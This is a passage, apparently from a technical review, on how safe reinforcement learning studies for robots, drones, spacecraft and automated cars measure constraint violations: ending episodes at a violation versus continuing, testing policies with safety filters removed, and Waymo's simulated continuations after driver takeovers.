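| Graded, with pᵢ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

They suggest that hard termination failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives a reward. The number of constraints makes this plausible. If a robot satisfied each of 60 independent constraints on 95% of steps, it would satisfy all 60 on only about 5% of steps.

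Because the method does not reset the robot at a violation, the robot kept visiting new states, but nearly all of them were worth zero. Early termination can therefore fail by removing the learning signal, even when it does not limit which states the robot visits. Grading alone was not enough with pᵢ = 1, because with so many constraints, one of them is usually near its worst recent violation, which puts δ close to 1. CaT kept pᵢ at 1 for collisions and foot forces, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints.

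Chane-Sane and colleagues obtained the zero for the ET-MDP with their own version, which used PPO and no recurrent network. The result is good evidence that ending episodes at the first violation does not, by itself, scale to dozens of constraints that an untrained robot cannot satisfy. It does not test Context TD3, which was tested on tasks with a single type of violation and a safe state at the start of each episode.

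The trained policies then ran on the real robot, making ten attempts at each of four obstacles per training run. CaT crossed the obstacles in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Success fell to 34% when the style constraints applied everywhere, including one that requires the robot to keep its body level, which makes climbing nearly impossible. A third version, which also turned the commanded walking speed into a constraint, succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

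### Where the graded rule loses its force

In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the scale mᵢ. They trained a simulated spacecraft with two arms to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it by pressing on opposite faces, and stop its rotation. The spacecraft has to move at about 0.1 metres per second during the approach, but should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second during the grip.

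If one constraint applies the tight limit to the whole mission, the approach exceeds it by about 0.09 metres per second in every batch, and the scale settles at that value. A dangerous drift of 0.01 metres per second above the limit during the grip is then only 11% of the scale, which gives a termination probability of about 0.03 per step when pᵢ = 0.25.

To fix this, they split the constraint in two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and the tight limit applies only while the arms touch the target. The tight constraint then has its own scale, based only on violations during contact, and the same drift gives a probability of about 0.5. They also doubled pᵢ to 0.5, which explains part of this increase. The separate scale accounts for a factor of about nine.

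Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the unsplit constraint exerts essentially no pressure during capture. That is fair for a single step, but the policy acts 50 times a second, and a drift that lasts one second at 0.03 per step removes about three quarters of the later reward. Their experiments still support the practical point, since they report that training with the unsplit constraint failed as they had predicted.

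The limit on the target's rotation also applies only during contact, for a similar reason. The debris tumbles from the start, and the spacecraft cannot affect that rotation before contact. A limit that always applied would suppress the reward from the first step of every episode, as hard termination did for the walking robot.

The final policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated missions. Test episodes ran for the full 30 seconds unless the debris hit the spacecraft's body, which never happened. The target rotates at 0.24 radians per second on average when the mission begins, and the limit during contact is 0.02, so nearly every mission must violate the limit at the first touch. Violations occurred in 3.55% of all steps, or about one second per mission. A test that ended at the first violation would have stopped almost every mission at the moment of capture and recorded almost no successes.

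The continued tests also measured safety and success separately when the debris tumbled faster than in training. At the highest tumbling rate, the spacecraft turned faster than its tight limit allowed on 38% of steps but completed 80% of missions without a collision.

### Early termination in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated add the stopping rule to PPO and to TRPO, a related algorithm. *Supported Algorithms* lists both under the heading ET-MDP. *On-Policy Algorithms* gives benchmark results after ten million training steps with a cost limit of 25. Selected results appear below, with reward first and cost second.

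| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lag | PPOEarlyTerminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 9,116 / 960 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 6,321 / 0.0 |
| Ant with a speed limit | 5,978 / 958 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 2,802 / 0.2 |
| Car, reaching goals (level 1) | 33.4 / 58.1 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 17.9 / 21.6 |
| Car, pressing buttons (level 1) | 17.5 / 374.0 | 0.3 / 55.5 | 4.5 / 25.0 |
| Point robot, reaching goals (level 2) | 25.5 / 159.3 | 2.0 / 41.2 | 6.1 / 25.0 |

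Across the eight navigation tasks, ten of the two algorithms' 16 cost results are exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero. This pattern fits a rule that ends an episode when its total cost reaches the limit, and it suggests that the same rule was active when the figures were recorded. The ET-MDP's written definition is slightly different. It ends an episode only once the cost exceeds the limit, which would give 26 with a cost of 1 per violation.

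The software's design makes such a carry-over easy. Ji and colleagues describe an "adapter", a layer between the simulator and the learning algorithm that researchers can swap to change the type of safety problem. If the stopping rule is in that layer, it caps any cost logged through the adapter.

Ending episodes at the cap makes no difference for the humanoid, because its average cost is zero and no episode came near the limit of 25. The ant's average cost is 0.23, so at most 1% of its episodes can have reached that limit. On these tasks the agents learned to stay within the speed limit, and they earned somewhat less reward than PPO-Lag.

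In the button task, by contrast, the car used up its budget in every episode and never learned to stay below it. It still learned something, since it earned 4.5 points for 25 units of cost, nearly four times as much per unit as unconstrained PPO. It also earned more than PPO-Lag, even though its episodes were cut short. Comparing the costs of 25.0 and 55.5 reveals almost nothing about which car is safer, because 25.0 is the cap.

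### Separating the training rule from the test rule

If a study trains one agent with termination and another with continuation, and measures each under its own rule, two effects mix. Termination in training may have changed the policy, and termination in testing changes the count for any policy. To separate them, a researcher can test both agents under both rules. Suppose the agent trained with continuation violates a limit in 60% of episodes but has learned to return after ten steps on average. The agent trained with termination does so in only 20% of episodes but then stays outside for 100 steps. The average violation counts per episode would be:

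| Training rule | Tested with termination | Tested with continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.6 | 6 |
| Termination | 0.2 | 20 |

A study that changed the training and test rules together would compare 6 with 0.2 and report a thirtyfold improvement. The agent trained with termination is three times better when both agents are tested with termination, but more than three times worse when both are tested with continuation. All of these comparisons can be correct, and only the full table shows that training with termination made violations rarer but longer.

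The experiment needs two sets of agents, one trained with termination and one without, but only one set of test runs, because a tester can get the terminated score by cutting the log of a continued run at the first violation. Both sets should use the same algorithm, network, starting states and number of simulated steps. Matching the number of episodes instead would give the agents trained with termination less experience, because their episodes can end early. Both sets should receive the same penalty r_e at the first violation, since otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of stopping with the effect of the penalty.

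Early termination can impair learning by removing the reward that follows a violation or by narrowing the range of states the agent visits. A third set of agents would show which is responsible. Their training episodes would continue in the simulator after the first violation, but the learning algorithm would count no further reward. If these agents learned as badly as agents whose episodes stopped, the missing reward would be the cause, and if they learned better, the cause would be the narrower range of states.

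Recovery is hard to compare across agents because an agent that rarely violates a limit provides few examples of what it does afterwards, and agents may cross the limit in different places and at different speeds. Starting some test episodes just outside the limit, from the same states for every agent, would allow a direct comparison of how quickly each one returns.

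## Experiments that remove the safety filter after training

A policy trained with a safety filter can fail in two ways when a tester removes the filter. It may violate a constraint but continue its task, or it may be unable to do the task. A test that ends at the first violation records both as the same failure.

### Crossing a limit or losing control

Both kinds of failure appear in tests of the simulated quadrotor that flies a figure of eight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained eight versions of its policy, with five random seeds each. Four trained without the filter and lost a fixed amount of reward, β, at every violation. The other four trained with the filter and lost reward at every correction, in proportion to a weight α and the square of the correction's size. Every test used the same 100 starting states, which the filter had certified as safe, so no flight began in a state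 that made a violation unavoidable.

The table gives average returns out of a maximum of 250, leaving out the penalties.

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
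| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

No test flight broke a limit with the filter on, but all eight versions broke limits with it off. Higher values of α or β led to fewer of these violations.

At the two lowest values of α, the policies evidently relied heavily on the filter to fly. The best return with the filter on came from α = 1, so a designer who tuned for that return would have chosen a policy that could not fly without the filter. Raising α to 10 lowered the return by 3.4 points, or 1.6%, with the filter on and raised it by about 180 points with the filter off.

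Hamilton and colleagues consider a policy dependent on the filter if its return or success drops significantly when the filter is removed. By this test, the policies with α = 10 and α = 100 are independent, but they still break limits without the filter, and a tester who looks only at return would miss those violations.

At α = 10, the average return is unchanged without the filter, but its standard deviation rises from 14 to 50. This could happen if about one flight in 20 scored close to zero and the others averaged about 220, although other patterns could produce the same figures. One of the five training runs can't have failed from every starting state, because the other four would then have had to average more than 250 points.

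A low return can mean that the flight ended early or that it went badly for a long time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let training episodes continue after violations but don't say what ends a test episode. Each step earns at most one point, so an average return of 222 means the flights lasted at least 222 steps on average. A drone that follows the path closely can't stay within its limits for much more than half a second at a time, so these flights must have continued after the first violation. A crash or a wider boundary could still have ended some of them.

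The average of 11.2 points at α = 0.1 remains ambiguous, because a drone could earn it by tracking perfectly for 11 steps and then crashing, or by staying about 1.25 metres from its moving target for the full five seconds. Either way, the drone was within half a metre of its target for at most 18 steps on average, so the policy could not do the task.

Ending each flight at its first violation would have shrunk these differences. A drone already on the path could have earned at most about 24 points, even if it would otherwise have earned 222. The filter-trained policies at α = 0.1 would have earned at most the 11.2 points they actually earned. The twentyfold difference in return would have become roughly twofold, and a reader could easily have concluded that both policies fail similarly.

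*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, the 2021 quadrotor study, reports a better result with a similar training method. Its filter, called a safety guide, plans 15 steps ahead. The policy proposes a probability distribution over actions, and the guide shifts it as little as possible while keeping the chance of leaving the safe region below 1% at each planned step. The agent loses reward in proportion to the shift. After a million training steps without a violation, the policy flew without the guide, and its test episodes averaged the full 250 steps.

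A full-length episode shows only that the craft did not crash or tilt more than 0.5 radians. The guide enforced stricter limits in training, keeping the tilt within 0.45 radians and the craft slightly above the ground. A craft tilted at 0.47 radians for a whole test would have reached full length despite breaking the guide's tilt limit on every step.

The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Pizarro Bejarano's policies at α = 100 averaged at least 202 steps without the filter, so they would look fairly safe if judged only by survival until a crash. The 2021 policies might show some violations if someone counted steps outside the guide's limits. The tasks also differ, because a hovering craft can earn nearly all its reward inside its limits, whereas the figure of eight leads out of them.

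The 2021 results come from the best five of ten training runs, chosen by average test performance. A policy loses only 0.25 points by hovering at a height of 0.1 for 250 steps but at least one point by crashing, so selecting the best runs probably favours those that did not crash. The tests show that the method can produce a policy that survives without the guide, but not how often the method produces one.

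Continuing past the tilt limit would have added little, because the simulator's equations are accurate only near level flight. In these equations, tilting the craft does not reduce its lift, so a simulated craft could hold its height while lying on its side, which a real one could not. Ending the episode at 0.5 radians keeps such flights out of the results. A tester could study violations of the guide's stricter limits by logging them and letting the flight continue until the tilt reaches 0.5 radians.

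### Whether interventions predict violations

A tester can also measure how much a policy relies on the filter without removing it. Krasowski and colleagues use the intervention rate. For filters that replace or project actions, this is the share of steps on which the filter changes the action. In their quadrotor experiments, agents that lost reward for each intervention had the lowest rates. It seems natural to expect a policy with a low rate to be safe without the filter too.

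Sun, Li and colleagues provide data for checking this in *Learn With Imagination* (2023). They trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles and, after each round of training, tested the policy for 10,000 steps without its safety filter. Some obstacles are solid pillars, which add a cost of 1 for each step of contact. Others are circular hazards that the robot can enter, which add a cost at each step equal to the robot's depth inside the circle.

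Their filter calculates a safety index from the robot's distance to an obstacle and how that distance is changing. A positive index signals danger. If a proposed action would raise the index too far, the filter substitutes the nearest action that would not.

The S-3PO method also trains the policy on violations that the safety filter prevents. At each step, the software simulates both the proposed action and the filter's replacement, then compares the resulting safety indices. If the proposed action would bring the index to 0.3 and the replacement would bring it to 0, the "imaginary" cost is the difference, 0.3. The robot carries out the replacement, but training pushes the largest imaginary cost in each episode toward zero.

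S-3PO's imaginary cost differs from the penalties in the quadrotor studies, which depend on the size of the correction. That size may not reflect the danger, since a slight change in steering may keep a robot from hitting a pillar, while a large change in open space may not affect safety. On a task with four hazards, S-3PO had a lower cost rate with the imaginary cost than with a cost based on the correction's size.

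The table compares S-3PO, TRPO (a standard algorithm) with the same filter, and TRPO alone. Costs are averages per test episode without the filter, and intervention rates come from training.

| Task | TRPO alone: cost | TRPO with filter: interventions | TRPO with filter: cost | S-3PO: interventions | S-3PO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0.24 | 32% | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.16 | 35% | 0.69 | 2.3% | 0.01 |
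| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.52 | 34% | 0.09 | 3.4% | 0.17 |
| Four-legged Ant, 1 hazard | 0.36 | 2.8% | 0.38 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Two-legged Walker, 1 hazard | 0.24 | 3.2% | 0.35 | 3.2% | 0.34 |

With one pillar, the filter changed 32% of the TRPO policy's actions, yet the policy touched nothing when it ran alone. Many of those interventions were probably early corrections, and the robot would have missed the pillar without them. With eight hazards, S-3PO had a tenth as many interventions as filtered TRPO but twice the cost. Across the nine tasks, S-3PO's cost was lower than filtered TRPO's on six, equal on two and higher on one. The imaginary cost usually helps, but a policy with a low intervention rate still needs to be tested with the filter off.

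Looking only at test costs, a reader could easily blame the removal of the filter for Ant and Walker violations that were already happening during training. When TRPO trained the Ant with the filter, the average cost was already 0.35 in the final round of training, and it rose only to 0.38 in the test without the filter. The policy hardly depended on the filter because the filter had given it little protection. The same is true of the Walker, where even S-3PO had a training cost of 0.27. Sun, Li and colleagues derive the filter's guarantee for simpler vehicles whose acceleration and turning can be set freely, which may explain why it fails on legged robots.

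Sun, Li and colleagues also prove that if a policy starts in a safe state and has no imaginary cost at any step, meaning that the filter never acts, it will follow the same path without the filter and violate no constraints. The proof needs a simulator without randomness or modelling errors. An average imaginary cost close to zero is not enough, because the paths with and without the filter can separate after one intervention. They leave the link between the averages to future work.

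Their paper does not state whether a violation ends a test episode, but the pillar costs imply that episodes continue. Each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, so the unfiltered average of 3.16 is possible only if some episodes continue after the first contact. If episodes had ended at the first contact, each average, including S-3PO's 0.01, would instead have been the share of episodes with any contact.

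Ending episodes at the first violation would have made the cost almost useless for hazards, because every robot would have had a tiny cost, even one that crossed a hazard in every episode. Suppose a robot drives straight across a circular hazard with a radius of 20 centimetres, moving one centimetre per step. Its depth inside the hazard rises from 1 to 20 centimetres and falls again, for a total cost of 4.0 in metres. A test that stopped at the first violation would have recorded 0.01, the same as for a robot that turned back at once.

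The zeros in the table are based on limited testing. Each test runs for 10,000 steps and an episode lasts at most 1,000, so a test includes at least ten episodes. The reported figures average two training seeds. If a test had only ten episodes and none had a violation, the true share of episodes with a violation could still be as high as 26%.

### Why safe demonstrations were not enough

A recent imitation learning experiment shows most clearly the difference between giving a policy safe actions to copy and making it safe on its own. In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying an expert instead of by earning reward. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated car to race around an L-shaped track. The expert was fast but violated its constraints in 31 of 120 test episodes. Filtering the expert's actions removed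 all these violations and increased the average lap time from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds.

A policy that copied the filtered expert violated the limits in 24 of 360 episodes (6.7%) when it drove without a filter. A policy that copied the unfiltered expert did so in 15.3% of episodes, and the filtered expert had no violations. A copied policy makes small errors that the filter would have corrected for the expert, and an error in one corner changes where the car enters the next.

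Cao and Borrelli's own method alternates between a training step that moves the network's actions towards the expert's and up to eight steps that move them towards the nearest actions the filter would accept. The filter checks the network's latest proposals before each of these further steps. The trained policy violated the limits in seven of 720 episodes (1.0%) and averaged 5.139 seconds per lap. When they instead added a weighted safety penalty to the imitation objective, the best weight resulted in violations in 5.8% of episodes, and a weight 100 times larger resulted in violations in 20.7%.

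Much of the improvement came from training on the states that a safer driver visits. The learner gradually took over the driving, while the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each state the car reached. Cao and Borrelli saved this data and used it to train new policies simply to copy the expert's actions, with no safety steps. Policies trained on data from a run with safety steps violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for policies trained on data from a run without them.

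For each training seed, the car started from 120 positions, and each run lasted up to 800 steps or 12 laps. A run counted as a violation if the car moved more than 0.55 metres from the centre line or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track. Lap times included only laps the car finished before its first violation.

Both measures would be the same whether the car stopped at the first violation or drove on, because neither uses anything that happens afterward. Only the rest of each run could show whether the seven violations were brief excursions or crashes. That difference may not matter much for comparing methods at a 1% violation rate, but it would matter for deciding whether to race without the filter.

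The average lap time also gives more weight to safe runs. A car that finishes all 12 laps contributes 12 lap times, while one that leaves the track on its third lap contributes two. If a policy tends to fail when it drives fastest, the average underrepresents its fastest attempts. The effect is negligible when 1% of episodes have violations, but at 20% it could change a comparison between lap times that differ by a few hundredths of a second.

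All the violations came from two of the six training runs. One policy had five in 120 episodes, another had two, and the other four had none. Cao and Borrelli describe a filter at run time as "a sensible fallback". Their guarantees cover the states in the training data, not every state the car might reach.

### Leaving the filter in place

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent loses no performance in the long run if it trains and runs with the same filter. This is the strongest theoretical support for the view that testing without the filter is irrelevant if the filter will always be there. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest region where safety can be maintained.

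The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together, and places no condition on the actions the policy proposes when the filter will replace them. A policy could command full thrust every time a quadrotor approaches the ceiling and still be optimal, because the filter substitutes a safe action. The theorem is therefore consistent with the policy either failing or succeeding without the filter.

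The accompanying experiments used a simulated car and two learned filters. One filter judged each action from a learned estimate of safety and let some violations through during training. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a stopping manoeuvre, and let none through. Another agent trained without a filter in episodes that ended at the first violation. It violated the constraint less often as it learned, so it acquired at least some ability to avoid violations on its own. Testing all the agents without a filter would show how much of this ability the filter-trained agents had acquired, but the main experiments do not include that test.

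A policy's own proposals still matter when an imperfect filter stays on. Suppose a filter misses one in every 1,000 unsafe actions, at random. In the task with eight pillars, the filter changed 35% of the proposals from TRPO and 2.3% of those from S-3PO. If all these proposals were unsafe, the filter would miss one about every 2,800 steps with TRPO and every 43,000 steps with S-3PO. The intervention rate is a poor predictor of violations with the filter off, but it is useful here because it measures how often the system relies on the filter being right.

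The 2026 study *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the case for a permanent filter to games between two robots. Two four-legged robots try to reach opposite ends of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The study proves that, if both robots have perfect filters and take only safe actions, neither can improve its expected result by switching to another safe strategy.

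Here the first violation ends the test because it decides the game, so stopping is part of the task rather than the tester's choice. A foot over the boundary and a collision with the opponent each count as one loss, even though the harms are very different.

The game also shows a limit of testing without a filter. The states a policy encounters depend on its opponent, so a policy that stays safe against the opponents it trained with may fail against a new one. Avoiding violations among fixed pillars with the filter off is little evidence that a policy will stay safe around a person or robot that moves in ways that exploit its weaknesses. The study keeps its filter partly for this reason, and trains it against an opponent that tries to cause failures.

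### Avoidance, recovery and unfamiliar states

A test without the filter that ends at the first violation measures how well the policy stays within the limits on its own. Continuing the episode also measures what the policy does afterward. A policy trained behind a filter may have encountered almost none of the states that follow a violation.

In the figure-of-eight experiments, policies trained with the filter spent roughly half a step per 250-step training flight outside the limits, while policies trained without it spent 168 to 207 steps there. A test that continues after a violation therefore compares a policy that has a lot of training experience outside the limits with one that has almost none.

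This is a good argument for termination if the goal is to compare how well two training methods teach avoidance. Suppose both policies cross the ceiling in 10% of flights. The policy trained without the filter returns after a few steps because it has often flown there, while the filter-trained policy stays above the ceiling for two seconds. Their violation counts then differ widely even though they are equally good at staying below the ceiling. A tester who reported only the counts would wrongly attribute the difference to poor avoidance rather than to the filter-trained policy's lack of practice outside the limits.

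The argument is much weaker if the purpose is to find out what happens when a filter fails in use. A drone can keep climbing past its ceiling even though its policy has never been above it. The policy's unfamiliarity with those states is a property of the system, and an engineer deciding how reliable the filter must be needs to know the consequences. A rare filter failure may be tolerable if the drone usually drops back within a tenth of a second, but it may not be if the drone usually flies away.

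A policy can also practise flying outside the limits without learning to come back. Pizarro Bejarano's unfiltered policies with β = 0 lost no reward for violations, so they learned to follow the path outside the limits and had no reason to come back before it did. At β = 1, the penalty for each extra step outside equalled the reward for a perfect step on the path, so coming back early was worthwhile. The high returns without a filter show that these policies kept control of the drone, but only the timing of the violations could show which of them had learned to recover.

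Ending the episode at the first violation doesn't fully remove the effect of unfamiliar states, because the policy can enter them before it violates a constraint. In the earlier example, the unfiltered quadrotor takes five steps, or about a tenth of a second, to climb from 1.8 metres, where the filter would have intervened, to its two-metre ceiling. The states it passes through are within the limits, but a policy trained with the filter has rarely or never experienced them. A test that stops at the ceiling therefore still partly measures how the policy copes with unfamiliar states.

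A tester can separate these stages by recording whether the filter would have changed each action while still carrying out the policy's action. After the first action the filter would have changed, the flight may enter conditions the policy did not experience in training. Suppose the filter would have changed an action in 30 of 100 flights, and the drone breaks a limit in 12 of those 30. In the other 18, the drone stays within the limits, either because the policy corrects itself or because the filter was too cautious. Continuing the 12 violating flights would show how many return within the limits.

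Only the first action the filter rejects has this clear meaning, because afterwards the drone is on a path that the filter would not have allowed, and the filter's calculation may have no safe solution. Running the filter silently also takes computing time. In the figure-of-eight simulation, training with the filter took 12 to 15 milliseconds per step, compared with 2 to 3 without it. That may be fast enough for a few hundred test flights even if it is too slow for the machine that will eventually run the policy.

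The imaginary cost in S-3PO uses similar information during training. The policy learns that a proposed action would have made the next state more dangerous, but the filter carries out a safe action instead, so the policy never has to deal with the dangerous state. An imaginary violation lasts one step, so it teaches the policy to avoid violations but gives it no practice in recovering from a real one. Agents trained with termination on violation also lack this practice.

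There is evidence that training can close some of this gap. Gadipudi and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions in their robot teams by training the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. Cao and Borrelli's results also depended heavily on which states were in the training data. If a policy fails because it is in unfamiliar states, adding examples from near and beyond the limits should improve it. Testing the policy before and after that training, with episodes that continue past the first violation, would show whether it had become better at avoiding violations, recovering from them, or both.

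When the task and the limits conflict, continuing after a violation also shows whether a policy can do the task at all. Gadipudi and colleagues' soft actor-critic teams reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes, so at most 1.7% of episodes were both safe and successful. A test that ended at the first collision could have suggested that the robots could not reach their goals, when they lacked only the ability to avoid each other, which needs a different fix.

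A success rate from a continued test can mislead in the opposite direction if readers do not see how many successes were safe. The tester can avoid this by sorting episodes into four groups, as in this invented example with 100 flights:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 30 | 33 |
| Task not completed | 10 | 27 |

The policy completes its task in 63% of flights but does so safely in only 30%. If a violation ended the flight, the safe success rate would still be 30%, but the unsafe successes (33%) and unsafe failures (27%) would merge into one group of violations (60%), unless the task was already complete when the violation happened. The tester would not learn that the policy can often finish its task after a violation, which matters if a brief violation is tolerable and an unfinished flight is not.

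The number of violating steps does not fully describe what happens after the first violation. A drone that follows the figure of eight but ignores its constraints may violate them on 200 of 250 steps, and one that flies off course immediately may violate them on 240. The counts are similar, although only the first drone is under control. If the second drone crashes after 50 steps and the episode ends, its count will be lower than the first drone's. Reporting the largest violation, the return and the reason the episode ended would distinguish the two cases.

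A continued test can also represent a filter that fails only briefly. For example, the tester could turn the filter off for half a second, turn it on again and record whether the drone gets back within its limits. Most filters may be unable to help a drone that is already above its ceiling, but Pizarro Bejarano's can still calculate an action there because its limits are softened. The policy has to avoid making things much worse during the half second, after which the filter can help it recover. A policy that drifts a few centimetres too high would probably pass, but one that loses control as quickly as those trained at α = 0.1 might not.

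## Physical machines and runs that cannot continue

A simulated quadrotor can stay above its altitude limit for as long as the tester likes. A real one may hit the roof or a person, so an operator or an automatic stop usually ends the flight first. In automated driving, a safety driver takes the wheel before anyone knows whether the car would have crashed. The tester can then only simulate what would have happened without the intervention.

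### Stopping rules on real robots

In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents improve policies on real robots, and each robot has to stay within a safe range of positions and movements. If it leaves that range, the attempt counts as a failure and an automated reset follows. The success rate measures how often the robot completes its task within its limits, but not how far outside them it would have gone.

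A real robot also keeps moving after the software ends the episode. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a four-legged robot for learning research, notes that interfaces such as Gymnasium do not specify timing, which matters on hardware. Suppose an arm crosses a boundary at half a metre per second, the controller detects the crossing 20 milliseconds later, and the brakes then slow the arm at five metres per second squared. The arm stops 3.5 centimetres past the boundary. If the log ends when the software detects the violation, it omits most of that distance.

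In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka robot arm to insert a USB plug. On hardware, they identified violations from signals such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone or a failure label, so damage that produced no such signal was not counted. A safety critic estimated the risk of each proposed action, and a recovery policy took over if the risk or the critic's uncertainty was too high.

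Shithil and Liu define risk as a discounted sum of all future violations, but the formula that trains the critic stops at the first one. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing too hard for ten steps in a row would score 6.5 under the definition and 1 under the training formula, the same as pressing too hard for one step. The recovery policy learned from human demonstrations that began near failure, so it mainly serves to prevent violations. In runs with the safety layer on, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods.

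If a run continues after an intervention, the intervention can affect the rest of the run. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares a filter that slows a robot along its planned path with one that pushes the robot away from danger. When a person was nearby, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with the first filter and 43% with the second. The second filter often pushed the robot into states its policy had not learned to handle, so a failure after such a push is partly due to the filter.

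### Emergency stops that cause falls

Cutting the power is a reasonable emergency stop for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid would fall over without power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid needs a fallback controller that keeps it balanced while bringing it to rest. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even holding still can be dangerous, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall.

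Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing at that moment. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains two estimators to predict this. The robot attempts a stop only if both indicate that it is feasible, and otherwise switches to a controller designed for falling.

Stopping a physical robot at a violation can cause a worse violation than the one that triggered the stop, whereas stopping a simulation only discards data. Suppose a humanoid robot exceeds a speed limit in 20 of 100 runs and falls during five of the resulting stops. A log that lists only five falls and 15 speed violations would make the policy look less stable than it may be. The tester should record all 20 speed violations and list the five falls separately as outcomes of the stop.

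### Small samples, wear and uncounted falls

Hardware tests are often small. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a ground robot with a safety filter completed all ten obstacle layouts, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. If neither system were better, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of the filtered robot doing better on all three layouts where their results differed.

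*CBF-RL* trained a policy in simulation with a filter, then ran it without the filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. This shows that the policy can work on hardware without its filter, but estimating how often it fails would take many repeated climbs, some of which might damage the robot.

Repeated runs also wear the machine out. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet while it was learning. If a tester runs one policy a hundred times and then another, the second policy is tested on a more worn robot. Alternating between the policies would spread the wear more evenly.

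Headline counts can also omit violations from earlier stages of training. *SafeExplorer* protects a learning robot with a recovery controller that had to learn by falling, in simulation or in a controlled rig. Training the controller for the simulated Ant took 17,723 falls. The method reduces falls by a factor of 2.0 compared with standard PPO if all of these are counted against a single training run, and by a factor of 29 if 40 runs share the controller.

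### When a simulation stops describing the machine

Continuing a simulation past a violation is useful only if the simulator still describes the real system. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) ends an episode if its wheel-legged robot swings a hip joint faster than 2.0 radians per second or falls over. At 2.1 radians per second, the robot may still be standing and the same equations describe its motion, so the simulation could continue and show how quickly the leg slows down. After a fall, a real robot might have a bent leg or a broken sensor that the simulator does not model.

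Violation counts after a crash can be meaningless. Suppose two simulated drones hit the roof at step 100. One slides along it until step 250 and records about 150 violations, while the other bounces off and records one. If the impact would have broken a real drone's rotors, the difference comes only from how the simulator models contact. Policies can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator's contact model, as happened in early experiments with the Open Ant.

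Even crossing a numerical limit can end a run on a physical robot. According to *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), exceeding the limit on electrical current triggers a protective shutdown, and landing too fast can fracture the hardware. The paper's training episodes therefore end at these violations. The limits start loose and tighten as the policy improves, so that learning does not stall. Because the limits change, violation counts from early and late training are not directly comparable.

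The bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws up to 4,500 watts when it jumps onto a one-metre table. This is close to the 4,640 watts that its battery protection originally allowed for 23 milliseconds, a limit the team raised to 7,356 watts for 80 milliseconds. In a simulator without this protection, the robot could exceed the limit and land safely, while the real one might lose power in mid-air.

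*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) ends a simulated drive when the car crosses safely, causes a collision or halts indefinitely. If the simulation software fails, the procedure discards the run and tries again, until there are about 50 valid runs for each type of perception error. Discarding these runs does not bias the collision rate if software failures are unrelated to danger. But suppose 60 runs include ten collisions and ten software failures. The collision rate among valid runs is 20%, while the true rate could be between 17% and 33%, depending on how the failed runs would have ended.

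### Waymo's simulated continuations

A safety driver's takeover, or disengagement, ends the automated run before its outcome is known. Drivers take over for many reasons, including that a collision looks possible, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened without the takeovers. Their data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all with a trained operator at the wheel. For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's last position and motion and the recorded sensor data, then simulated the next few seconds. They used the software version that had been driving at the time, because a newer one might have learned from the same event.

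Schwall and colleagues first simulated other road users on their recorded paths, which sometimes overlapped with the simulated Waymo car. For example, the Waymo car might slow for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing, and the operator might take over and speed up again. The driver behind never had to brake, so that driver's recorded path could run through the simulated car. When a path overlapped, they replaced it with the output of a model of how people avoid collisions, which adds a reaction time, braking and perhaps a swerve. They then checked again whether the vehicles touched.

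Less than 0.1% of takeovers, 27 in all, led to a simulated contact, so there must have been at least 27,000 takeovers, most of them unrelated to safety. Counting every takeover as a failure would have overstated the number of contacts about a thousandfold. According to The Robot Report, companies including Cruise and Waymo have called raw takeover counts misleading.

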